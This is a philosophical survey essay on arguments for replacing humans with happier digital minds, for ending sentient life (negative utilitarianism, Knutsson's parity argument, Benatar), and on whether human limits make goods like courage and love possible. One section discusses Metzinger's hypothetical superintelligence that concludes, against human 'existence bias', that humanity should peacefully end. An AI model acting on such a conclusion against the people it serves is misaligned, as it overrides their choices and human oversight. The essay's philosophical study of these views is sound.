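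Dietrich (2007), in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argues that we should replace ourselves with machines because we behave badly. He says that humans are destroying other species, and that evolution has left us with tendencies to rape and child abuse that education will not remove. He concludes that we should build machines with the better parts of our nature and then leave the world to them. To the objection that machines brought up on a purely scientific worldview would never feel awe, and so would produce no art, he answers that consciousness and other unsolved problems of philosophy would give them plenty to wonder at. He moves too quickly from the claim that violence has evolutionary roots to the claim that education can't do much about it. A planner who wants to maximise welfare would also need a further argument, since well-behaved machines might be miserable.

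Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described "super-beneficiaries", beings whose welfare might exceed ours by far more than Shiller's argument needs. *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin 2023) discusses three of the ways digital minds might qualify. They might feel pleasure more intensely than our biology allows. They might think faster, and so fit more experience into each hour. Or we might copy them in enormous numbers. These advantages multiply. If a thousand copies of a mind each felt ten times as much pleasure as a human at any moment and ran a hundred times as fast, together they would enjoy a million times as much pleasure in a year as one human does.

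If welfare is measured by adding up pleasure, human interests would then hardly count. Conklin accepts that a utilitarian may have some duty to create such beings, but she thinks other considerations override it. Because computers need scarce metals and a lot of energy, she argues that a growing digital population would damage the environment, exhaust its own resources and threaten human survival too. Her argument relies on today's technology being wasteful, whereas Shiller expects artificial beings to need fewer resources than we do. Nobody can settle which of them is right before such beings exist.

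Great efficiency would also mean that keeping humans took few resources. In an online discussion, *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, one commenter credits Bostrom and Shulman with a compromise similar to Pearce's, in which 99.99 per cent of reachable resources go to producing pleasure and 0.01 per cent to humanity or its descendants. A total utilitarian who accepted this would avoid a conflict with nearly everyone else by giving up only one ten-thousandth of the resources.

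### Whether the successors would feel anything

The case for replacement assumes that the successors would be conscious. In the Times Higher Education article *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reported that several people working on artificial intelligence already thought it might be good if all humans were replaced by computers, which could be happier and live longer. He objected that it was far from clear that computers, however clever, would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living.

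Shiller assumes that artificial consciousness is possible and defends this only briefly. He says that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, we should be able to build creatures who act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think they have experiences like ours. He admits that this is open to debate and that it is very reasonable to doubt we could ever know.

Expert opinion gives him some support. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 50 per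 cent chance that someone will have created one by 2050, and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that these figures may be too high because they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

Respondents also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years of its creation digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. That capacity includes the capacity to suffer, and respondents leaned only slightly towards expecting digital minds' welfare to be positive overall. Optimists mentioned deliberate design for well-being, while pessimists mentioned mistreatment and suffering during training. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries, meaning minds with more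 than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, would contribute much to the total within ten years. This is only a limited problem for the case for replacement, because ordinary digital minds could also produce much welfare if there were enough of them.

A planner could be 90 per cent confident that digital minds are possible and still not know whether the machines in front of her were conscious. Let *p* be the probability that they are, and suppose that they would score 150 in total if conscious and nothing if not, while humans would score 30. The expected score from replacement is 150*p*, which exceeds 30 whenever *p* is above 0.2. If conscious successors would score a million times as much as humans, any probability above one in a million is enough. A planner who maximises the expected score would therefore risk the whole future on machines that were probably unconscious, provided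 the possible gain was large enough and she ignored the chance that they would suffer. Most people will find this reckless, particularly as she could wait for better evidence.

Most of the experts doubted that the successors could fare well without feeling anything, for example by getting what they want. Caviola and Saad think the experts may have underrated the arguments for this possibility.

### Whether anyone loses if we never create them

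Even if we could be sure that the successors would be happy, none of them would exist to complain if we decided not to create them. Many people think it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, but not wrong to refrain from creating someone whose life will be happy.

The philosopher Peter Singer finds it difficult to explain why creating a happy being would not be good if creating a miserable one is bad. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, agrees with Singer that we have a reason to create happy beings. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends this asymmetry and rejects what she considers McMahan's two most compelling arguments against it.

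Shiller can allow that nobody would be wronged. The future victims of climate change would not have existed without our pollution either, so if wrongdoing requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, it is hard to say what is wrong with polluting. But this comparison helps him only when somebody will exist whatever we do. McMahan distinguishes choices in which the same number of people will exist from those in which the number varies. We might have as much reason to create a person who will live to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60, as we have to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. It is much harder to believe that creating someone who will live to 60 is as important as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, though both choices add sixty years of good life.

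Killing people to replace them is like the second comparison, because existing people die to make room for others who need never have existed. Gradual replacement is closer to the first if one artificial child takes the place of each human child. The asymmetry therefore casts doubt on a duty to fill the planet with extra digital minds, but it leaves open whether the next generation should be artificial.

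### Whether people are containers

Critics often complain that total utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness. If only the total amount of happiness matters, nothing is lost when one person is replaced by another who is equally happy.

Singer tried to avoid this result for people without giving up utilitarianism. In *Practical Ethics* he argued that beings with no awareness of themselves over time are replaceable, while people are not, because they want to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created for the purpose should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a preference in order to satisfy it gains nothing, like running up a debt and then paying it off. Having plenty of water, for example, is no reason to make ourselves thirsty.

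McMahan thinks this answer fails because we begin life with no projects or ambitions, and if acquiring and fulfilling them only took us back to zero, satisfying our desires could never make life good. Singer tried to repair his view by adding other goods, such as pleasure and friendship, that can justify creating people even though some of their desires will go unmet. McMahan replies that if those goods can outweigh a new person's frustrated desires, enough of them can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. If they can't, it is hard to see how having children could ever be permissible.

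In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell defends utilitarians by distinguishing between valuing one thing, total welfare, and valuing each person's welfare separately. Someone who can save only one of two strangers should feel torn, though she would be indifferent between two banknotes of the same value. A utilitarian can feel torn too, because each stranger's welfare matters in its own right and saving one does not cancel the loss of the other.

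This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable, but it does not change what utilitarians should do. A planner who valued each person separately and still maximised the total would replace everyone if that increased the total, though she would have reason to regret each loss.

McMahan gives more weight to the interests of people who already exist than to the good of creating new ones. He admits that enough happy newcomers could still outweigh one existing person. He therefore also accepts a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, which holds even when killing would produce a better outcome. He does not think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that it and the priority for existing people will together always rule out replacing people in practice.

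That is a convincing answer to Jamieson's case, in which everyone is killed, but it does not apply to Shiller's plan, in which people live out their lives and have artificial successors. Someone who accepts the Future Beneficence Principle and expects the successors to be happy would have to find something valuable in humanity that better lives could not replace in order to reject that plan.

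## The case for ending sentient life without replacement

Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would think it better if nobody came after us. Advocates of replacement think happy successors would make the world better, but to this person the successors' happiness has no value, and they might suffer.

People have reached this conclusion in very different ways. Negative utilitarianism seems to imply it, although critics of the theory say so more often than its supporters do. David Benatar bases his argument for it on a claim about the pleasures and pains of people who never exist. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a benevolent machine that reaches it by studying us. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

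### The benevolent world-exploder

Karl Popper suggested that utilitarians should aim for the "least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied by imagining a ruler who could end the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so ending the race would reduce suffering. Popper's principle, taken alone, would therefore make it the ruler's duty to end the race, an act Smart thought we would rightly call wicked.

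The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in 1955, as Knutsson (2019) notes in *The world destruction argument*. Hedenius aimed it at his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

Smart's point also applies to single deaths. A painless killing would benefit the victim by sparing him future toothache and illness, so mourning him out of sympathy would be irrational. A negative utilitarian can still oppose murder because it distresses the bereaved and makes society chaotic. These objections don't apply if everyone dies at once, because nobody is left to grieve or to live in the chaos.

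Popper had two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and both seem to forbid what the ruler does. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and the ruler's victims would not live to suffer it. This reply works only against people who value freedom as a means to less suffering. Someone who thinks tyranny is wrong in itself can still condemn the ruler, but is then not strictly a negative utilitarian. So Smart's argument refutes, at most, strict negative utilitarianism, which Popper may never have held.

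Smart thought ordinary utilitarians could explain why the ruler's act was wicked by pointing to the happiness many of the victims would have had. Philosophers have used the argument ever since as a reason to prefer total utilitarianism. Tännsjö appears to have endorsed it in 2015, a year before he wrote about a sky full of blissful robots.

### Knutsson's parity argument

Knutsson thinks total utilitarians are in no position to use this argument. He sets out five cases, two of which count against negative utilitarianism and three against total utilitarianism.

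| Case | What someone can do | Theory that makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative utilitarianism |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would otherwise hold more suffering than happiness | Total utilitarianism |
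| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and put beings with greater total well-being in their place | Total utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Do the same in a paradise where nobody suffers | Total utilitarianism |

Total and negative utilitarians can make the same three replies. Knutsson looks for a reply that helps total utilitarians more than negative utilitarians and finds none.

Utilitarians can say that killing everyone would be less objectionable than it sounds. A total utilitarian might add that her theory recommends it in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does, but Knutsson sees no clear way to count possible situations. Only total utilitarianism recommends the killing in some of them, such as when the replacement adds both happiness and suffering. A total utilitarian can also describe how wonderful the successors' lives would be, and a negative utilitarian can reply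 by describing the torture that people will go on inflicting if humanity survives.

Knutsson thinks the negative utilitarian has the better excuse for killing, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds. His examples include putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. Killing people to make room for extra happiness seems much harder to justify.

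These examples give the negative utilitarian less help than Knutsson suggests. We put down an injured animal for its own sake, and the officer shoots an attacker, but most of the victims in Elimination threaten nobody and want to go on living. Total utilitarians can also defend the killing in Traditional Utilitarian Elimination as the lesser evil, because the future would be bad on balance. They can't use that defence in Suboptimal Paradise, which is enough for Knutsson, who only needs to show that their theory is no better off than negative utilitarianism.

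Another reply is that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice. Both kinds of utilitarian have tactical reasons to compromise with people who want to live. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Surviving humans might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe or spread it there. A total utilitarian who tried to replace us would risk losing a vast amount of happiness, or even creating vast suffering, if the attempt failed.

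Knutsson also mentions that if the universe is very large, it probably contains other agents who reason as we do. Someone's decision to kill everyone for the sake of her values would then be evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do things she would hate for the sake of theirs. This consideration counts equally against both theories.

He concludes that nobody has shown that killing everyone is more likely to be the best option under one theory than under the other. He seems right, but the reply is weak whoever makes it, because few people who think the ruler's act is wicked would change their minds if they learned that no animals would ever evolve again.

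The last reply comes from indirect utilitarians, who say people should develop a good character and follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right whenever it was the best option, and this applies to both theories. He adds that the best character may differ from person to person, so it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. An indirect utilitarian could say that others would notice something was wrong with such a person and refuse to cooperate, but a negative utilitarian can say the same.

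Knutsson expects similar results for prioritarians, who give extra weight to the well-being of the worst off. He also imagines a theory that values well-being, beauty and courage. Its followers might have to destroy the world and replace it with a happier, more beautiful one if they could do so courageously.

The parity argument is persuasive against total utilitarians who cite Smart's ruler. It gives much weaker support to negative utilitarianism itself, and Knutsson doesn't claim that it shows the theory is true. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing innocent people, as McMahan does, can reject the killing in all five cases.

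### Ending a near-perfect world

Pointing out that total utilitarianism has similar implications does not answer the Paradise with Suffering objection to negative utilitarianism. Suppose ten billion people will live long, delighted lives, and one of them will stub a toe. A negative utilitarian must prefer an empty world, because nobody suffers in it. A total utilitarian would also destroy a paradise, but only if a world with more well-being replaced it.

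Knutsson's argument is about killing, and he separates it from the general objection that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. That objection applies even when no one is killed. Suppose the people in this paradise all happily decide not to have children, and that one of their grandchildren would otherwise have stubbed a toe. A negative utilitarian must still think it fortunate that the grandchildren will never live.

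One way to avoid this problem is to give suffering extra weight while still counting happiness. If the paradise contains a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and suffering counts a thousand times as much, the total is still 999,000. Knutsson instead takes the more radical view that positive well-being doesn't exist, so he thinks the empty world would lack nothing of value. When he considers the high points of his own life, he finds mainly relief. Most people will say they have felt something better than relief, but he thinks they may only be disagreeing with him about what to call "positive".

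Pearce's programme would remove the problem if it succeeded completely, since neither a world of pure bliss nor an empty world contains any suffering. But abolition would take time, and people would suffer in the meantime. If the ruler could end all sentient life today, and none would evolve again, a strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer that to a century of research followed by endless happiness.

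### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar doesn't need to assume that happiness counts for nothing. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), restates the argument of his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which rests on four claims:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. It is bad when there is no pleasure only if somebody is deprived of it.

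Benatar then compares a world in which someone exists with one in which that person never exists. He argues that never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, while the absence of pleasure is no disadvantage because it deprives nobody. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure a life contains.

He illustrates this with two people called Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it.

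Benatar's main reason for accepting the asymmetry is that it explains four things many people already believe:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake having failed to create a happy one.
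- We are rightly sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

People use the belief about duties against Shiller when they say that nobody loses if we never create happy machines. Anyone who rejects replacement for that reason already accepts part of Benatar's argument.

Some critics explain these beliefs differently. David Boonin holds that a happy life can be better for someone than never existing. But he thinks we act wrongly only when our choice makes things worse for someone who actually exists at some time. Parents who create a miserable child make things worse for that child, but a couple who decide against having a happy child make things worse for no one who ever exists. This explains the belief about duties without implying that life is always a harm.

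Benatar replies that Boonin's principle explains none of the other beliefs on the list, because they are about reasons and regret, not duty. He also asks why we should care about making things worse for actual people but not about failing to make things better for them. That is a fair question, but Boonin could similarly ask why, if the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, the absence of pleasure isn't bad even when nobody misses it. Benatar calls his asymmetry a fundamental moral truth. Both philosophers have to take some principle as basic, and Boonin's doesn't commit him to thinking that every birth is a misfortune.

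Other critics accept the asymmetry but deny that the conclusion follows. Suppose a life would contain 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Even if the absence of the pain would be worth 10 and the absence of the pleasure nothing, existing would be worth 20, which is more than the 10 for never existing. Benatar answers this kind of objection by denying that the pleasure is an advantage over never existing. When he calls absent pleasure "not bad", he means that it is no worse than pleasure somebody actually has.

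This answer shows that his argument depends on the claim that a joyful life is no better than no life. That is much stronger than the claim that nobody misses the pleasures of people who never exist, which almost everyone will accept. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also thinks that the asymmetry exists but that it does not show that it is better never to have been.

Benatar defends the stronger claim with an imaginary species, the shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. It seems bizarre to think the universe is worse without them. But the example may seem compelling only because the pleasure is silly. People might feel differently about a lifeless planet that could have been home to friendship and music.

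Brown, a philosopher at Glasgow, points out that Benatar says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life containing only good. It follows that a single moment of pain, such as a stubbed toe, would make an otherwise perfect life worse than no life. So Benatar, like the negative utilitarian, would prefer an empty world to a nearly perfect one, at least when choosing whether to create it.

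### Dying out without killing

Benatar thinks it would be better if humans and other sentient species became extinct. But he accepts only dying-extinction, in which people die naturally and nobody replaces them, not killing-extinction, in which someone ends the lives of existing people.

Benatar can do so consistently because he uses different standards for starting a life and for continuing one. People who don't yet exist have no interest in existing, while people who already exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live. He thinks the prospect of missing a limb, for example, is enough to make a life not worth starting, though hardly anyone would think a missing limb makes a life not worth continuing.

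Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett object that the asymmetry seems to favour death as well. When someone dies, the pain stops, which is good, and nobody remains to miss the pleasure. Benatar answers that death can deprive the person who was alive beforehand. Epicureans, who think death harms nobody, must reject this answer, but they already have trouble explaining how killing harms its victims.

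Benatar and a negative utilitarian would treat the same life differently. If a living person has 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain ahead of her, Benatar can count both and conclude that she has good reason to go on. If she does not yet exist, he holds that the pleasure gives us no reason to create her, while the pain gives us a reason not to. A planner who followed him would leave everyone alive and create nobody. A negative utilitarian planner would count only the 10 units of pain in either case.

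Dying out could still be cruel to the last people, who would have nobody to look after them in old age. Benatar therefore allows that creating some new people might be justifiable to make the decline gentler. This concession makes his proposal more humane, but by his own account it also means harming the new people for the benefit of others.

### Whether lives are worse than people think

Benatar's separate argument about the quality of human lives also supports ending procreation. He begins by claiming that people are unreliable judges of how well their lives are going. Most of us remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. We also get used to misfortune, and because we compare our lives with other people's, we overlook harms that everyone suffers.

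He then lists what we overlook, from everyday discomfort to serious illness, and concludes that most people's lives are much worse than they believe. He also argues that procreation would be hard to defend even if he were wrong about most lives, because every child runs some risk of a terrible fate. He compares parents who take that risk to people playing Russian roulette with a gun pointed at someone else.

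Saul Smilansky objects that most people say they are happy, and that people in better-off societies tend to report more happiness, as we would expect if the reports were accurate. Benatar replies that people everywhere could be overestimating how good their lives are, even if lives in better-off societies are better. That is possible, but people could also overestimate lives that are good, so showing that they exaggerate does not show that their lives contain more bad than good.

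Brooke Alan Trisel objects that Benatar measures lives against perfection. Benatar accepts this and compares it to marking essays out of 100, where a teacher can set the pass mark anywhere. But the comparison leaves open where the pass mark for starting a life should be, so Benatar still has to show that human lives, which clearly fall far short of 100, also fall below that mark.

The argument from risk seems stronger because it doesn't depend on most lives being bad. The question is whether parents may expose a child to a small chance of agony for the sake of a large chance of happiness. We let people take such risks for themselves, but, as Benatar points out, the child has no say. Someone who thinks good lives can compensate for bad ones will still find the risk acceptable when it is small enough.

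Some writers share Benatar's conclusion but not his reasons for it. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, call the asymmetry argument "incomprehensible" and the argument from poor quality of life "unconvincing". They object to procreation because they think parents can give their children's lives meaning only by training them, before they can judge for themselves, to value having children of their own.

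### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

If people are biased in favour of life, a less biased judge might reach a different verdict. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent machine that surpasses humans in every kind of reasoning, including moral reasoning, and respects our interests and the values we gave it. He uses it to ask what a kind and clear-sighted observer would conclude about us.

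The machine first finds empirically that sentient creatures suffer and have frustrated preferences far more often than they could discover themselves. For almost all of them, it concludes, the bad outweighs the good over a lifetime. It also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because a creature in pain urgently wants its state to change and feels that it is losing control and falling apart. Humans dimly recognise this when they think it more important to help someone in misery than to make a contented person happier.

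The machine infers from this asymmetry that we value reducing suffering even more than increasing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist. It also predicts that we will disagree because of our "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to prolong our own existence. Metzinger thinks evolution gave us this bias whether or not our lives are worth prolonging.

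The discovery and the asymmetry could each provide much of the support for the machine's conclusion alone. If almost every life contains more suffering than happiness, a total utilitarian would also want to stop creating such lives, even without giving suffering extra weight. If suffering matters enough more than happiness, the machine could reach its conclusion even about lives that contain more happiness than suffering. But the intuition that we should help the miserable first supports only some priority for suffering, and a very happy life could still be worth creating under that priority. Metzinger leaves open whether the priority would be absolute.

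Existence bias is a plausible reason to distrust our judgement about whether to go on living. It less clearly distorts our views about creating other people, since Metzinger describes it as a drive to preserve oneself. Creatures with good lives would also evolve this bias, so having it is no evidence that our lives are bad.

Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction and assigns it no probability. He wants to show that a purely benevolent mind could conceivably conclude that creating new people is wrong, a view called anti-natalism, and that humanity should peacefully come to an end. He also says his empirical premise "might be false", or that we might make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give us lives with a positive balance, perhaps with the machine's help. He calls this Scenario 2, which is close to Pearce's abolition. Even then, he thinks wild animals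 would go on suffering, and that even a superintelligence probably could not free them.

### What the designers put in

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees many reasons for thinking that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and he finds merit in the idea of existence bias. But he objects that Metzinger's machine could not simply work out what ethics requires, because people have never settled exactly what they mean by "ethics". Its designers would have to decide that first, and their decision would shape the machine's answer.

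The machine's designers might tell it to infer our values from what we choose. It would see people choosing to live and have children, and could never conclude that these choices were biased. Or they might tell it to work out what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent. It could then find a bias, but there are many ways to make a person's conflicting desires consistent, with different results. Teaching the machine by example would leave the same problem to whoever picked and labelled the examples.

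Suppose a woman wants to have children and also wants nobody to suffer. If the machine treats her wish for children as basic, it will look for ways to make their lives better, but if it treats her wish to prevent suffering as basic, it may tell her that her wish for children is a bias. The machine could not work out which wish should give way from knowledge of her brain alone.

Metzinger denies that there are moral facts, so unlike a moral realist, he can't answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them whatever its designers thought. He says the machine would only be trying to find what is in our own best interest, but "best interest" needs defining as much as "ethics" does.

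Gloor also thinks the scenario leaves out too much of what people care about. It includes their suffering and happiness, but not their goals or what gives their lives meaning. Someone may accept years of hardship to write a book or raise a family and still be right, by her own standards, to think her life worth living.

Gloor then asks whether we would let the machine reach Metzinger's conclusion. We could rule it out from the start by treating the wish to go on existing as something no argument can overturn. That would protect us from an answer we would hate, but also stop us from learning that we had been wrong, as people often have been about morality. If the machine could persuade us by argument, without trickery, he thinks we might accept its conclusion. Otherwise, we would have to decide whether to trust its designers or ourselves.

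Gloor himself would look for a future that people with very different values could support, with comparatively little suffering and safeguards against things going badly wrong. He thinks this probably excludes universal anti-natalism, since so many people would oppose it, but could include Scenario 2. He would let people keep some suffering, such as the fear and aching muscles of rock climbing, if they thought it necessary for a good life.

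## The case that human limits make human goods possible

Some philosophers go further than Gloor and claim that rock climbers could not have what they value in climbing if nothing could go wrong, because climbing would take no courage if nobody could fall. They make similar claims about love and achievement, so they think a planner who ended our vulnerability or our deaths would also end much of what makes human lives good.

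Their arguments differ in detail but share a form:

1. Courage, care for other people, achievement and certain kinds of love make up a large part of a good human life.
2. Each of them has some limit as a part, such as danger, need or the shortness of life.
3. Nobody can have a good without its parts.
4. So removing the limit removes the good.

A hedonist can reject step 1, but an objective-list theorist can accept it.

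Even if step 4 is true, the planner may be right to remove the limit. Suppose a vulnerable life contains 40 units of good and 25 of suffering, which leaves 15. An invulnerable life with only 20 units of good and no suffering is better by 5, even though something valuable has been lost. If the vulnerable life contained only 10 units of suffering, the vulnerable life would be better by 10. So anyone who uses this argument against the planner also has to show that the extra good the limits make possible outweighs the suffering they bring.

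### Parts and means

Defenders of limits often mix this argument with a weaker one, that limits are useful. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy*, an essay on Martha Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle, explains the difference using friendship. Friends give good advice, but other people could give it too. Aristotle also thought we come to know ourselves accurately only by watching our friends. That would make friends indispensable, but only as a means to self-knowledge. Nussbaum goes further, saying friendship is part of a good life because we cannot describe such a life without it.

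A limit can be useful as a replaceable means to a good, or because the good cannot exist without it. A deadline may help someone finish a book, but so might a strict editor. Hardship may be the only way to teach patience now, but a planner with advanced technology might find another. No technology, however, could give people courage when there was nothing to fear, or victory in a game that nobody could lose.

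The weaker argument can even count against limits. *Recognising Humanity* (Haldane, 2008) quotes Peter Geach's remark that "Men need virtues as bees need stings", which suggests that virtues protect us from danger. A bee with no enemies could lose its sting and be no worse off. Similarly, we admire firefighters, but we don't start fires to create more of them. If courage is good only because the world is dangerous, a safer world with less courage is an improvement.

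Some Christian writers expect people to need virtues even in paradise. *And All Shall Be Changed* argues that we need virtues mainly to enjoy perfect conditions. People would need temperance to enjoy any pleasure forever, and courage to enjoy the full bodily presence of God. If this is right, immortals could have all the main virtues and step 2 is false. But this courage sounds rather different from courage in physical danger, unless there is something to fear in paradise.

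### Calypso's offer

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays on her island. He admits that his wife Penelope, who will grow old and die, is less beautiful than Calypso. He sails home anyway, expecting to suffer on the way.

Nussbaum discusses Odysseus's choice to leave Calypso's island and refuse immortality in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She thinks readers want him to leave because the qualities they admire in him, such as courage and resourcefulness, would have no use there. Homer's gods have light-hearted love affairs, and they cannot risk their lives for one another. A god who could cross a stadium in an instant would also have achieved nothing as an athlete, because we admire a runner for what she can do with human legs.

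Nussbaum distinguishes two ways of going beyond ordinary human life. In external transcendence, people leave the human condition behind and live as another kind of being. In internal transcendence, they become more perceptive, generous or brave within a life that still has human limits. She recommends internal transcendence and thinks that people who long for the external kind are confused, because they hope to keep human goods in a life where those goods could not exist. She does not want us to put up with every disease, and she thinks it reasonable to struggle even against death. But it is hard to see where she would have us stop, since each cure pushes a limit back a little and enough cures would remove it.

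In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), Nussbaum had already described risk as part of virtue. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as saying there is "no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage". She also thought that loving someone despite the instability of love has a beauty that a completely trustworthy love would lack. In an interview with Bill Moyers published by The Marginalian (2026), she says that being good means being open to moral ruin by something one could not have prevented.

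Nussbaum applied this reasoning to death in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). She argued that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, that moderation is a virtue only for creatures that can become ill or die from excess, and that justice and generosity concern sharing things people need to stay alive, such as food. In her view, if children could survive without their parents, and citizens without their city, human relationships would become as optional and playful as those of Homer's gods. She also thought people would pursue many activities less intensely if they could repeat them indefinitely.

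Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replied that immortals would still have plenty to lose. They could be disfigured, ruined financially or separated from people they loved, and facing this would take courage. Parents would still have to protect their children from physical and psychological damage. A failed marriage might matter even more, since the unhappiness could last indefinitely.

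Fischer's reply seems right about courage, and Nussbaum's 1986 wording allows for it, because she mentions serious damage as an alternative to death. But the reply works only for immortals who can still be hurt, so it doesn't help a planner who wants to remove every kind of danger.

Nussbaum has since changed her mind about death. In a lecture for *Chicago's Best Ideas*, she attributes the 1994 argument to "Younger Martha" and calls it flawed. In her essay for *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, a 2013 collection, she concludes that most deaths are bad for people because they "interrupt their cherished projects". She still doubts that living for ever would be desirable. Soifer (2017), reviewing the collection, reports her worries that the rich would gain immortality at the expense of the poor, that the world could not support everyone for ever, and that relations between the generations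 would suffer. These are serious worries about the effects of immortality, but they don't show that death is part of any human good.

### Love that can break

In *Dignity and Vulnerability*, Harris (1997) makes a similar case about care. He compares good character to wine. Part of what makes a liquid wine is that it can turn to vinegar, so a synthetic drink that tasted the same but could never spoil would not be wine. He thinks loving parents are similarly fragile. A mother whose child dies may be unable to function or lose the will to live because of what is good in her character. He argues that making her strong enough to withstand any loss would damage her character more than the breakdown does.

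Harris does not claim that courage depends on having a breaking point. Courage needs danger, but a perfectly courageous person could withstand any danger worth facing. He disagrees with Nietzsche's suggestion that whatever does not destroy the best people makes them stronger. Some of them, he argues, break down because they care so much.

If Harris is right, we love our children only if losing them would shatter us, but that doesn't require us to actually lose them. A planner could therefore prevent every child from dying before their parents without changing the parents' love. Courage is different because it requires some real danger, or at least something people believe is dangerous.

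Dependence may also be part of some virtues, since nobody could receive help graciously without ever needing it. Haldane compares Nussbaum with Alasdair MacIntyre, who argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that philosophers have paid too little attention to how much we need one another. Aristotle's magnanimous man enjoys hearing about the good he has done for others but not about the good they have done for him. MacIntyre considers this a fault because a good person should also know how to receive help graciously.

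But people could need teaching, company and advice without needing anyone to nurse them through cancer, so this virtue justifies some dependence but not the worst of it. Dependence also has dangers. Haldane notes MacIntyre's point, taken from Michel Foucault, that institutions which look after people can conceal and protect great inequalities of power.

### Williams on living too long

Bernard Williams thought that living for ever would be bad for us because of what we are like. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is now bored and emotionally cold, and refuses to take it again.

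Williams begins by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive, as when someone wants to eat well if she is going to live anyway. Others, which he calls categorical, give a person a reason to stay alive. For example, a woman who wants to finish a novel or see her children grow up has to stay alive to do so. Williams therefore thinks death is usually bad for people who still have categorical desires, even if they are very old.

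He then presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to live for ever. If my character stays much the same, I will eventually have done everything that could interest a person like me, and my categorical desires will run out. If my character keeps changing and new things interest me, the person living in ten thousand years may have nothing to do with what I care about now, so her life could be wonderful without giving me a reason to want it.

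Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He says some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as proving to yourself that you can climb a certain mountain. Others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable if we leave enough time in between. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) also questions whether people need new experiences to avoid boredom. Williams could reply that someone who wants dinner only on condition that she is alive might enjoy it every evening and still have no reason to go on living. But someone who loves music may want to live to hear more of it, and that desire is categorical too.

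The second half of the dilemma seems to prove too much. A ten-year-old has good reason to want to grow old, even though hardly any of her interests will survive until she is sixty. Perhaps it is enough that each stage of her life develops from the one before. An extremely long life could also develop in this way, although she might find it hard to care about its distant future.

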